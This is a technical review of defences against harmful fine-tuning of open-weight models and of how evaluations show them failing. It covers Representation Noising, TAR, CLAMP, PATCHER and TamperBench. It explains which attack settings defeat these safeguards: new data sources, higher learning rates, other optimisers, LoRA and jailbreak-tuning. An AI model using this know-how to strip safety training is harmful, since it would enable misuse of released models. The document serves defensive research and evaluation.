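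A much smaller change was enough to break the defence. HEx-PHI is another set of 330 harmful questions, similar to BeaverTails but with a different source, different formatting and some new categories, such as malware. After a model was immunised on BeaverTails, an attack with 100 BeaverTails examples produced a harm score of 0.06, while an attack with 100 HEx-PHI examples produced a score of 0.74.

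Withholding all examples of a type of harm from the defender only slightly weakened the defence when the attacker's data came from the same dataset, but a new dataset containing mostly familiar types of harm defeated it. The model's resistance seems to have depended more on where the data came from than on the type of harm they described.

Rosati and colleagues closed the gap by continuing immunisation with 230 other HEx-PHI examples, after which the score following the HEx-PHI attack fell to 0.01. However, this extra round used a learning rate 15 times higher than in the original immunisation, and the paper gives no capability scores for the resulting model, so some of the improvement could have come from damage to the model's general capabilities.

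In an appendix, the paper describes poor cross-domain performance as an expected weakness of neural networks, and not a major limitation if defenders collect data from every domain they care about. Its limitations section states that defenders are unlikely to have data that closely match the attacker's, which makes the method less useful. The HEx-PHI result supports the second view, because a defender could reasonably have believed that BeaverTails covered harmful questions.

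### Changing one part of the attack at a time

Li and colleagues looked for the same weakness in newer methods, mainly for images. Every method they tested simulates or assumes a particular attacker, and they suspected that the protection was fitted to that attacker. To test this, they kept the harmful capability the same and changed one component of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the training settings or the starting weights. They made the same change when attacking the base model to keep each comparison fair.

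The researchers tested four methods. IMMA alters an image generator so that a simulated attacker's loss stays high, and MIMA extends this to several concepts at once. CondNum works on image classifiers and raises the condition number κ of the harmful task, which slows gradient training. CLAMP changes how training proceeds so that even thousands of steps make little progress. The researchers tested it on image generators, classifiers and language models.

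For the generators, imitating an artist's style stands in for harm. The attacker fine-tunes on 20 captioned images. The score, SGR, is the percentage by which immunisation reduces the attacker's success. The table averages the paper's results over five artists: Vincent van Gogh, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
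| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Source of the images | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Several aspects of the data together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate (highest tested) | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting weights (largest change tested) | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Even against the expected attacker, the protection was modest, since an SGR of 20 means the imitation scored only a fifth lower for similarity. Every change reduced the protection further. When changes to the data were combined, the largest drop was for IMMA on Kelly McKernan's style, where the SGR fell from 23.57 to −1.53. The negative value means the immunised model learned the style slightly better than the base model, although with a standard deviation of 1.57 the result is hard to distinguish from zero. CLAMP kept much more of its protection for the same artist, with its SGR falling from 37.18 to 31.92.

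SGR fell mainly because the attacker got better imitations from the immunised model. Because SGR is a ratio, it can also fall when the attack becomes less effective on the base model, but that contributed less here. At the higher learning rates, the immunised model's similarity score rose by between 0.038 and 0.209, while the base model's rose by no more than 0.002 for any artist and sometimes fell, by up to 0.024.

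Li and colleagues changed the released model's starting weights without changing its outputs at all, and this removed more than half of the average protection. The protection must therefore have depended on the particular weight values, which testing the released model's behaviour could not reveal.

MIMA did no better. Across four groups of two or three artists, its mean SGR was 20.77 against the expected attack, 8.20 when the captions changed, and −5.30 at the highest learning rate. At that rate, the immunised model imitated every artist in every group more closely than the base model did.

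Protection fell less uniformly on classifiers. The four stand-in tasks were recognising car models, dishes, flowers and, in a second car dataset, vehicles in internet photographs. The attacker trains only a final layer added to the released network. When the attacker used knowledge of the immunised network to alter the training images, CondNum's SGR fell from 20.99 to −2.25 on the first car dataset. On the internet photographs it fell only from 35.58 to 26.55, so most of the protection survived. Random alterations of the same size helped the attacker much less. These results therefore assume an attacker with some skill, but changing the training settings, which takes almost none, also helped. With a different optimiser, CondNum's SGR on the internet photographs dropped to 10.09.

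### When the defender has no real harmful data

In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed the defender's data instead of the attacker's. They assumed the defender knew which classes a classifier should not learn to recognise but had no real photographs of them. They used an image generator to make substitutes from the class names, then immunised the network on these images with CondNum. The attacker trained on real photographs as usual. The SGR fell from 20.99 to 6.71 on the first car dataset, from 35.58 to 6.45 on the internet photographs and from 5.61 to −4.98 on flowers.

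Many defenders are in a similar position and can name a danger more easily than they can collect examples of it. The failure also doesn't require a clever attacker. The defence lost most of its effect because the defender had learned about the harm from the wrong pictures.

Li and colleagues ran IMMA with five different captions for each artist instead of one, but the added variety did not improve resistance to unfamiliar captions. The SGR averaged 18.8 against a caption from the defender's set and 8.8 against an unfamiliar one, close to the 9.1 that IMMA achieved with a single caption. An analysis of the immunised weights from the original single-caption version found that immunisation had acted most strongly on the defender's wording and only indirectly on the visual style, which may explain why unfamiliar captions are a problem.

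Li and colleagues also immunised models at the attacker's learning rate, using the lower of the two increased rates. The average SGR was then 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, compared with 6.8 and 20.6 when the rates did not match. They attribute the failures in general to overfitting, meaning that the defence fits the simulated attacker too closely. This explanation seems incomplete for the learning rate, because matching the attacker's rate should then have helped. These methods may be unable to withstand faster training.

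### How far the results apply to language models

The evidence on language models is more limited. Li and colleagues immunised three small models, with 1.5 to 2 billion weights, using only CLAMP. They split a collection of harmful requests into 596 for the defence, 238 for the attack and 358 for scoring. After an ordinary attack, between 0.56% and 4.81% of the immunised models' answers were harmful, depending on the model and which of two classifiers judged them.

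The attack was weak, so this is weaker evidence of in-domain generalisation than it appears, even though the attacker's examples were new to the defender. For one model, a harmful rate of 1.24% corresponds to an SGR of 79.55, which implies that the same attack raised the base model's rate to only about 6%, leaving little harmful behaviour for immunisation to prevent.

The researchers then changed the wording of the attacker's training requests. The harmful rate rose to between 59.84% and 82.34%, and the SGR for the model just mentioned fell to −3.61. The new wording also made the attack far more effective on the base model, so the experiment tested resistance to a stronger attack as well as to unfamiliar data. Even so, the low rates under the ordinary attack did not predict what a determined attacker could achieve.

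Li and colleagues recommend that an evaluation state which parts of the attack it holds fixed, then vary each one separately before combining them. The separate tests are worth keeping because, in two of the ten pairings of method and artist, a single change to the data produced a stronger attack on the image generators than the combined changes did. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments cover few artists, concepts and datasets. Direct testing is still needed to show whether a method that fails to protect a painter's style would also fail to prevent instructions for fraud.

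### How much breadth a defender can ask for

All of these changes to the data kept the harmful capability the same, so they test in-domain generalisation in the original sense. It seems reasonable to require a defence to pass these tests, because an attacker can always find other examples of the same harm, and harmless users lose nothing if training on those examples fails too.

Cross-domain generalisation is harder to justify. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* argues that a defender may want protection against many types of harm that overlap only slightly. That is a good reason to want it, but it doesn't explain how immunising against one harm would protect against another. The two harms must have something in common that immunisation can obstruct. Poisons and explosives both require chemistry, for example, so a defence against one might hinder the other. It is much less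 obvious what either has in common with racist abuse. The paper calls it an open question how much cross-domain resistance is realistic.

Refusal is the best candidate for a common element, because an attacker has to overcome it whatever the subject. If every refusal depended on the same mechanism, protecting that mechanism might be enough. The evidence for a single mechanism is mixed. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separated a general harm signal in a model's activations from components specific to each category. The specific components also affected refusal, and the general signal alone did not fully explain the model's safety behaviour. The two are connected, however, since most of the specific components strengthened the general signal in later layers. The study did not test harmful fine-tuning, but it gives some reason to doubt that a defence could protect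 only one shared mechanism.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety unevenly, affecting malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than other categories. The authors suspect that the original safety training had covered some categories better than others. If so, part of the unevenness comes from how developers train models and might be correctable.

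The other difficulty is that harmful tasks often have more in common with harmless ones than with each other. A phishing email resembles a genuine message from a bank more than it resembles instructions for making a weapon. A defence broad enough to cover both harms might have to make it harder for a model to learn general skills, such as writing persuasively or giving clear instructions, that many harmless users want to teach it.

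*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studied training a model to give harmless answers to requests it would at first have refused. This can also make the model more willing to answer harmful requests, even though a content filter would find nothing to flag in the data. The training did not cause a general breakdown. One such model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused 3.5% of a separate set of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before training. A defence that completely blocked this kind of training would also make it harder to correct a model that refuses too much.

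Representation Noising did not stop harmless fine-tuning from making a model's responses more harmful. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a harmless dataset of about 52,000 instructions and answers, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of their responses from 1 to 5. The base model's rating rose from 1.02 to 1.68 and the immunised model's from 1.16 to 2.13. The paper describes this as a successful defence because the final rating is still low, but the immunised model's rating rose more than the base model's. Preventing any increase could mean preventing the model from learning Alpaca, which would stop many users from teaching it to follow instructions.

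None of this proves that broad resistance must destroy trainability. The immunised Llama model learned several harmless tasks well, but these involved turning sentences into structured data, which has little in common with harmful question answering. Resistance and trainability are more likely to conflict on harmless tasks that closely resemble the harm. A defender who immunises a model against phishing, for instance, could check whether it still learns to write ordinary business correspondence, and one who immunises against toxic language could check whether it learns to moderate comments.

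Until such tests exist, it is probably safer to collect immunisation data for each serious harm, from several sources, and to claim protection only for those harms. Collecting this data is expensive, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that publishing it could give attackers the material they need.

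## Does resistance extend to other ways of fine-tuning?

The 2024 definition of generalisation varies only the attacker's data. But an attacker who holds the weights also chooses the learning rate, the number of steps, the optimiser, and whether to update all the weights or use LoRA. Later evaluations also test whether a defence holds across these choices. This is arguably the more pressing test, because changing a setting is easier than finding new harmful data. Li and colleagues found that raising the learning rate alone removed most of the protection from their image generators. There is now similar evidence for language models.

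### Why a single setting can mislead

At a very low learning rate, the harm score stays flat for both immunised and base models. At a slightly higher rate, the base model learns the harmful behaviour shortly before the experiment ends. An immunised model that needs three times as many steps won't learn it in time, so a test at this rate alone would suggest complete resistance, even though the defence only slowed the attack. At higher rates, both models learn the behaviour within the allotted steps, and at the highest rates, training ruins both models.

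A sweep repeats the attack at several learning rates. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues swept from the lowest to the highest rate at which the base model could learn. Below 10⁻⁶, training never reached its target in the steps available, and above 3 × 10⁻⁵ it became unstable and ruined the model. If a defence holds at every rate in between, researchers can rule out a poor learning rate as the reason the attack failed. This conclusion applies only to the optimiser, dataset and maximum number of steps they used, and an attacker can change any of these.

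The base model may be a poor guide to the highest learning rate worth testing. Training can take larger steps when the loss is flatter, and Rosati and colleagues suspect that Representation Noising works by flattening the loss. If so, the immunised model might learn at rates that would break the base model, and a sweep that stops where the base model breaks would miss them. It would be safer to keep raising the rate until the immunised model breaks too.

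### Relearning hazardous biology

The main comparison in that paper uses WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25. Most of the defences are unlearning methods, which try to remove such knowledge from a trained model. The attacker fine-tunes all the weights on 1,020 of the questions, and the researchers test the model on 255 others.

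Each step uses six questions, so one pass through the training set takes 170 steps. The researchers allowed three passes, or 510 steps, but stopped a run early if accuracy rose above 60% or if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. They mark the runs stopped for doubled perplexity separately because a ruined model is of little use to the attacker.

The table gives the average number of steps over three seeds, with the final accuracy in brackets. A value of 510 means the attack ran out of steps in all three runs.

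| Model | Accuracy before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.482 | 93 (0.607) | 30 (0.651) | 20 (0.618) | 20 (0.629) | 10 (0.609) |
| ELM | 0.204 | 120 (0.607) | 33 (0.635) | 30 (0.634) | 23 (0.621) | 20 (0.671) |
| Representation Noising | 0.325 | 510 (0.468) | 40 (0.629) | 30 (0.616) | 30 (0.627) | 33 (0.650) |
| RMU | 0.259 | 510 (0.558) | 40 (0.625) | 33 (0.626) | 30 (0.634) | 23 (0.651) |
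| RR | 0.251 | 300 (0.595) | 33 (0.609) | 30 (0.639) | 23 (0.610) | 23 (0.643) |
| TAR | 0.290 | 510 (0.307) | 126 (0.609) | 76 (0.620) | 66 (0.638) | 66 (0.618) |
| GradDiff | 0.227 | 510 (0.444) | 223 (0.574) | 90 (0.618) | 70 (0.616) | 50 (0.624) |
| NPO | 0.282 | 510 (0.506) | 66 (0.613) | 46 (0.612) | 40 (0.616) | 46 (0.631) |
| NPO-SAM | 0.275 | 510 (0.456) | 73 (0.605) | 46 (0.617) | 43 (0.626) | 63 (0.651) |
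| Deep Ignorance | 0.408 | – | – | – | 510 (0.476) | 126 (0.618) |

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, which, like the earlier task blocking, simulates fine-tuning attacks during immunisation and adjusts the weights to withstand them. At the lowest learning rate, 510 steps of attack, or three full passes through the data, raised accuracy only from 0.290 to 0.307, which is still close to guessing. At 10⁻⁵, accuracy reached 0.638 in about 66 steps, using roughly 400 questions, less than half of one pass. A researcher who tested only the lowest rate would have missed this failure.

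At the four higher rates, TAR made the attacker take three to seven times as many steps as without a defence, a larger increase than most of the other methods produced. But the attacker needed so few steps without a defence that even seven times as many was only 66.

The results at the lowest rate make several other defences look stronger than they are, for a different reason. The target accuracy of 0.60 is well above the undefended model's starting accuracy of 0.482. The attacks on RMU and NPO had reached 0.558 and 0.506 when they ran out of steps, so they failed by the paper's rule, although both models had by then passed the undefended model's starting accuracy. A tenth method, SimNPO, behaved almost exactly like NPO and ended at 0.499. Of the defences that lasted 510 steps at this rate, only TAR kept the model near its starting accuracy.

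Averages can also hide large differences between seeds. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the attack on GradDiff took 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. Three runs would give these figures if two succeeded after about 80 steps and the third ran to the limit. In that case, someone who tried only the third seed would have concluded that GradDiff resists this attack.

Deep Ignorance lasted longest at the two highest learning rates. Its developers filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data, so the model had much less to relearn. This is far more expensive than immunising a finished model. Deep Ignorance also used a different base model, which learned nothing useful below 10⁻⁵, so its step counts are not directly comparable with the rest. The other methods share a Llama model, but it is unclear which one, because the table's caption names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the appendix names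 Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SpecDef, the paper's own method, collapsed within about ten steps at every rate, which the researchers count as a success for the defender.

Drawing the training and test questions from the same benchmark also made the attack easier. The undefended model's score rose from 0.482 to above 0.60 in 10 to 30 steps at most rates, and some of that gain may have come from familiarity with the style of the questions. The step counts therefore measure how soon test performance returns, which may be sooner than the model becomes useful to someone in a laboratory.

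### The same sweep with harmful questions

Rosati and colleagues ran a similar sweep, training two released immunised models on the harmful answers in BeaverTails. They stopped when a classifier judged more than 60% of the answers to 64 test questions to be harmful. The figures in brackets are the final share of harmful answers.

| Learning rate | No defence | Representation Noising | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
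| 10⁻⁶ | 293 (0.62) | 2,597 (0.10) | 2,597 (0.58) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 (0.69) | 216 (0.61) | 103 (0.62) |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 76 (0.70) | 143 (0.65) | 76 (0.63) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 (0.65) | 130 (0.70) | 76 (0.65) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 (0.75) | 63 (0.65) | 46 (0.66) |

The attack again takes thousands of steps at the lowest rate and far fewer at all the others, but the ranking of the two defences is reversed. TAR did more than Representation Noising against relearning. Here, TAR gave almost no advantage, while Representation Noising roughly doubled the attacker's work. Which defence resists better seems to depend on the harm, so each task needs its own sweep.

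The step count alone can be misleading. At the lowest rate, TAR lasted all 2,597 steps because its final score of 0.58 was just below the stopping point, but by then most of the model's answers were harmful.

### Other optimisers and low-rank updates

The results of a learning-rate sweep with one optimiser don't carry over to another, because the same rate can have different effects. With AdamW, the usual choice for language models, the attack on the ELM model took about 26 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. At the same rate with Muon, a newer optimiser, Rosati and colleagues had reached an accuracy of only 0.29 after 765 steps. Raising Muon's rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ brought the attack to 0.61 in about 316 steps. A researcher who switched to Muon without retuning the learning rate would have mistaken a badly configured attack for a strong defence.

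LoRA also needs its own range of learning rates. To remove the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the researchers used LoRA at learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, far above the range that worked when they trained all the weights. The attack took 580 steps at the lowest of these rates and about 193 at the highest. The small number of trainable weights is little protection in itself, since as few as 70 steps were enough in another configuration that applied LoRA to a single layer.

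It is less clear how much the choice of optimiser strengthens an attack once the learning rate is right. *TamperBench* (a benchmark that applies many attacks to many models) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Allowing two more optimisers in a search of 70 trials produced no stronger attack than AdamW alone, whereas increasing the harmful dataset from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best harm score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. But this model had no special defence for an optimiser to get around. Rosati and colleagues report that optimisers which use the curvature of the loss undid earlier defences very easily, and they recommend including them in future tests.

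### Searching for the strongest attack

A sweep over five learning rates leaves the other settings fixed. *TamperBench* searches several of them together and gives every model the same treatment. Its main experiment covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added, and nine attacks:

- fine-tuning on harmless text, either of all the weights or with LoRA, to represent accidental damage;
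- fine-tuning on harmful answers, again in both forms;
- fine-tuning on harmful answers translated into French;
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training data with the kind of framing that jailbreak prompts use;
- an attack that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, an optimisation program ran 40 trials. In each trial it chose a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, a maximum number of steps between 16 and 1,024, a learning-rate schedule, a prompt format and, for LoRA, the number of added weights. The program used the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, as a patient attacker might. The attack on internal representations ran with one fixed configuration because it needed seven to eight times as much compute.

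The harm score *h* is StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. The capability score *u* is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The researchers discarded any of the 40 trials in which *u* fell by more than 10% of its value before the attack, then reported the highest *h* among the rest.

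The limit on *u* excludes attacks that get a high harm score by badly degrading the model. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score had dropped from 59% to 18% accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The limit also prevents the search from rewarding settings that merely exploit the automatic rater.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 within the limit. Among models of 7 to 8 billion weights with no added defence, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Training all the weights on harmful answers gave an average score of 0.82 across the models, and LoRA gave 0.81, so low-rank attacks were nearly as effective and presumably took less compute. One form of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 and was the most effective attack on 14 of the models.

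Smaller models often scored lower after an attack, but mainly because they gave worse answers. The 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and the 8-billion-weight version averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. In shorter searches on two larger models, fine-tuning with LoRA on only 64 examples produced scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. There is no sign that size alone will make fine-tuning attacks harder.

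Reporting the best of 40 trials is deliberately harsh, and it fits how open models spread. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. One person can find settings that work and share the result, so nobody else needs to search. However, this method doesn't report how many steps an attack took. A defence that increased the number of steps needed from 16 to 1,000 would get the same score as no defence if the attack eventually succeeded.

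### Which defences held

None of the defences withstood every attack while keeping the model useful. TAR came closest among the five released models. Its worst harm score was 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88, and after malicious attacks it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% without a defence. The size of TAR's advantage depends on the rater. When a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT's scores was the rater, TAR averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

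Much of TAR's benefit may come from making the model less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 expected from guessing. 22% of its answers did not include the letter of an option, which the instructions required. When another language model graded the answers without requiring the letter, accuracy rose only to 0.24. TAR's developers had reported a smaller loss on the easier MMLU, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

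This also weakens the limit on *u*. The researchers calculate the permitted 10% loss from each defended model's own score, so an attack on the TAR model only has to keep accuracy above about 0.16. That threshold protects very little capability, and with 560 questions, chance alone can change a score by as much as the permitted loss.

CRL, which trains a model to group its representations of harmful prompts together, avoided this damage but resisted only accidental harm. After fine-tuning on harmless text, the average harm score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without a defence. After malicious attacks, it was 0.85 in both cases.

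*TamperBench* also reimplements seven defences and applies each to three models. Four of them ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, including Booster, which tries to reduce how much the model learns from a simulated harmful training step. TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models to below 0.10, while the harm score after attacks stayed at 0.70 or more. CTRL itself may not have caused its loss of accuracy, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data led to a similar loss.

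Developers designed these defences for weaker attackers, so the researchers repeated part of the test with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of both the defences and the attacks. Under these conditions, Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full LoRA attack, models with the same tuned defences had harm scores of at least 0.82. The defences may therefore be useful on a fine-tuning service, where the company can cap training steps and filter the data, but they offer little for open weights, where nobody can enforce such limits.

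### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, which *TamperBench* cites, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. In the relearning comparison, none of the earlier defences in the table lasted longer than about 126 steps on average at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

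Some of this gap reflects differences in measurement. Step counts from different papers are not directly comparable, because a step with 64 examples contains more than ten times as much training data as a step with six, and researchers disagree about what ends a run. But the sweeps suggest that much of the gap comes from how thoroughly developers search for attacks. The same TAR model can last for 510 steps or 66, depending on the learning rate, so even an honest developer who stops looking for better attacks too early will report the larger number.

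*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* limits its claim to its own tests, describing TAR as the first method that is robust under the testing "that we consider". The later results do not contradict this claim, but they show how little it guarantees about attacks outside the paper's own set. With 26 attacks, the paper's evaluation was still one of the more thorough of its time.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* drew attention to this problem in 2024, and *TamperBench* cites it as evidence that unreliable testing had already led to contested and overturned conclusions. Rosati and colleagues later followed its advice by shuffling the attacker's data differently for each seed. The study also made them wary of reimplementing other people's defences, so they used models that others had already trained and released. This avoids judging a defence by a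 bad reimplementation, but it leaves out every method whose developers released no model.

### Longer attacks during immunisation

One response to these failures is to strengthen the simulated attacker. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that existing defences fail against fine-tuning of all the weights because they simulate attacks that are too short. TAR simulates several steps, but it starts a new attack for every update of the defended model. A defence that needs 1,000 updates, with 500 steps per attack, would therefore take 500,000 attack steps.

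The paper's method, PATCHER, reuses each attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then returns to the original weights θ and trains them for several updates on this loss:

*L* = α × ℓ(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × ℓ(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on safe answers. The first term is low if the model would still answer safely after the recorded attack, the second is low if it answers safely now, and α sets the balance between them. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the updated model and repeats the process. If each attack is used for 50 updates, the half-million steps in the example fall to 10,000.

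The paper supports longer simulations with a bound on σ, the relative error in the gradient that the defender trains with. The error is measured against the gradient that would best preserve safety after the real attack. For a small learning rate η:

σ ≤ η × [*M*₋ × *T*_test + *M*₊ × *G* × (*T*_test − *T*_train)] + smaller terms

*T*_test is the length of the real attack, and *T*_train is the length of the simulated one, which must not exceed *T*_test. *M*₋ and *M*₊ limit how sharply the losses on harmful and safe answers can curve, and *G* limits how large the gradient of the harmful loss can be relative to that of the safe loss. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second part of the bracket. If all three constants equal 1 and the real attack lasts 500 steps, going from 50 simulated steps to 500 lowers the bound from 950η to 500η. The first part remains however long the simulation is,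 and it grows with the length of the real attack, so the bound doesn't guarantee resistance to an attacker who fine-tunes for a very long time. A second result in the paper shows that reusing an attack adds only a term in η², which is small if the defender doesn't reuse it for too long.

The experiments fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on three harmful datasets. These are the percentages of successful harmful requests on one of the three test sets, AdvBench:

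| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 57.4 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 68.2 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 77.7 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

PATCHER had the lowest attack success rate in all nine combinations of attack data and test set, but its margin varies widely. The abstract reports a 67.5% reduction in attack success compared with the next-best method, which matches the BeaverTails row. With Toxic-DPO, the reduction on the same test set is about 6%, and most harmful requests still succeed.

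TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine combinations. It also had no effect on Qwen3-8B in *TamperBench*, so it may transfer poorly to other models or depend heavily on its settings. Either way, outperforming TAR here is weak evidence for PATCHER, and the comparison with ordinary safety training is more informative.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also reports that PATCHER withstands attacks with different numbers of steps, amounts of data and proportions of harmful examples. The theory covers fewer cases, because it assumes that the simulated and real attackers use the same data and learning rate. A real attacker can change either, and changing the learning rate was enough to defeat the earlier defences.

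## Stability, and perplexity as a test of it

Most people who download an open model have no harmful plans for it, and many never train it at all. Immunisation should not leave them with a worse model. The stability condition compares the two models before any further training:

*u*(immunised model, *D*_ref) ≈ *u*(base model, *D*_ref)

Here *u* is the capability score and *D*_ref is a reference dataset of harmless text or tasks. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is one of the easiest ways to test stability because it needs no questions or labelled answers. It reliably detects severe damage, but it is a poor guide to how much capability a mildly damaged model has lost.

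### What the definition leaves open

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* does not specify the reference dataset or how large a gap still counts as "about the same". For trainability, it does include a tolerance, ε, for the difference in training steps. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), which concerns unlearning, has a more precise rule that a defender could borrow. It allows perplexity to rise by at most 10%, both on text the model should retain and on a separate test set. This limit applies separately to each set and to each random seed, since an average over seeds doesn't describe any one model.

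The definition also doesn't settle whether safety counts as part of performance. The paper's guidelines suggest that it should, and that immunisation should not make a model easier to jailbreak, less trustworthy or more biased. Otherwise a defence could block harmful fine-tuning while making it easier to get harmful answers without any training. Rosati and colleagues checked Representation Noising for fairness, resistance to adversarial prompts and exaggerated safety (refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous). In general, the method did not change how safe the model was in ordinary use. Safety needs its own tests because a model could stop refusing dangerous requests and still predict encyclopaedia articles as well as before.

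### Other meanings of stability

The formal stability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* covers only the model before an attack. In optimisation, training is stable if the loss doesn't diverge, or grow out of control. SpecDef meets the paper's condition while deliberately making training unstable in the optimisation sense. The paper also uses the word loosely when it recommends testing attacks up to a learning rate high enough "to ruin stability", since that advice concerns a model under attack.

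Lasting protection belongs under resistance, although the word "stability" might also suggest it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) aims separately for forgetting that is hard to reverse and for a model that stays as close as possible to the original on everything else. A defence can achieve either without the other. *POP* (2026), a paper on pruning (removing parts of a network so that it takes less compute to run), uses "stability" in a way closer to the immunisation sense, treating perplexity on Wikipedia text as an indication of the compressed model's stability.

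### The retain term

Training a model to be bad at something can easily make it worse at other things. The usual safeguard is a retain term, a part of the loss that rewards the model for keeping its other abilities. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives the general form:

*L* = *L*_forget + λ × *L*_retain

The first term pushes the model away from the unwanted material. The second is typically the ordinary loss on data the model should still handle well, and λ sets its weight. If λ is too small, the model's general abilities suffer, and if it is too large, the unwanted material may remain. Some methods instead use KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to penalise the model for changing its predictions on that data, even where the original predictions were wrong.

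In Representation Noising, ℓ_stability is the retain term. Rosati and colleagues added it because raising the loss on harmful answers can damage a model's general language ability. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens without a retain term. It used three algorithms to make two language models unlearn small sets of Wikipedia passages. One of them, gradient ascent, only raises the loss on those passages and has no retain term. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it multiplied perplexity by 5.20 on the passages to be forgotten, by 3.80 on other passages about the same subject and by 2.42 on passages about different subjects. With the other two algorithms, perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65 even on the passages to be forgotten. The algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a retain term.

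A retain term directly protects only what its data cover. In the main Representation Noising experiments, these data were refusals, so nothing in the loss specifically rewarded remembering history or arithmetic. The model may keep such abilities anyway, but only a test on material outside the retain data can show whether it does. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how difficult it is to keep test material separate from training material. It measures perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that it describes as neutral and excluded from unlearning. But the method's training prompts also come from WikiText sentences, so the test may favour the method by using familiar kinds of text.

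SpecDef needs no retain term, because its added layers cancel its changes to the weights. In exact arithmetic, the outputs would be identical to the original model's. Rosati and colleagues tested it with singular values multiplied by 1,000, 100,000 and 1 billion. Perplexity changed by no more than 0.02, and accuracy on four general benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point, sometimes upwards. Rounding errors could explain changes this small.

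### From token loss to perplexity

To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a text and record the probability *p* it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss for one token is −ln *p*, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*]

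Suppose a text has three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| Average | | 1.386 |

The perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would also have a perplexity of 4, so we can read perplexity as an effective number of options. A perfect model, which gave every correct token a probability of 1, would have a perplexity of 1.

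The 2024 demonstration of the four conditions reported that the base model's average loss on RedPajama text was 3.87, which corresponds to a perplexity of exp(3.87), or about 48. Small differences are easier to judge in perplexity than in loss. If immunisation had raised the loss to 3.97, the curve might still have looked steady on a graph, but perplexity would have risen to about 53, an increase of 10.5%, which is just over the limit in *Deletion You Can Check*.

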